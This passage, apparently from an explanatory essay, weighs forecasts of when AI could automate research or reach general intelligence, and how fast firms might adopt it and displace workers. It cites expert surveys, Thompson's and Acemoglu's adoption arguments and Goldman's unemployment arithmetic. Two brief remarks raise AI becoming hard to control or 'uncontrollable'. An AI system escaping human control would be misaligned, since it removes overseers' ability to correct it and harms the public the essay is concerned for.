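In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI progress. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). This is close to the faster date above, but the match adds little confidence if both dates come from extending similar trends.

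*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence, with the median expert expecting it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But its definition is very demanding, because AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that automated AI research in 2028 but was a mediocre courtroom lawyer wouldn't meet that definition.

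The 2050 date also depends on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so these answers imply only about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. The institute's experts may again be too cautious, as they were on tests. Even if they are right, AI could become hard to control well before it meets this definition.

### From ability to adoption

Forecasters who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about jobs. Tawil calls people "alarmed" if they expect AI to replace a large part of office work within roughly a decade, and "patient" if they expect it to change work more gradually. Neil Thompson, who wrote *Expertise* with Autor, makes a "patient" argument in the Goldman Sachs podcast. He says an employer can automate a task only if AI can do it, can get the information it needs, and costs less than a person. For example, a doctor's office might use AI to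 check people in, but once someone asks for medical advice, the AI needs access to private records.

Thompson therefore expects large firms to automate before small ones, and many minor uses to take a long time or never happen. He compares AI to a rising tide that workers can see coming rather than a sudden wave, though he admits the tide could rise fast. Acemoglu expects delays because most employers still lack a reliable AI product that works as simply as Microsoft Office. By October 2026, only 23% of American workplaces had made AI part of their regular work, according to Infobae.

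Goldman's forecast is very sensitive to how quickly firms adopt AI. If they took five years instead of ten, the same 15 million workers would lose their jobs at a rate of 3 million a year. If each took a year to find a new job, that would add about 1.8 percentage points to the unemployment rate, even without a recession.
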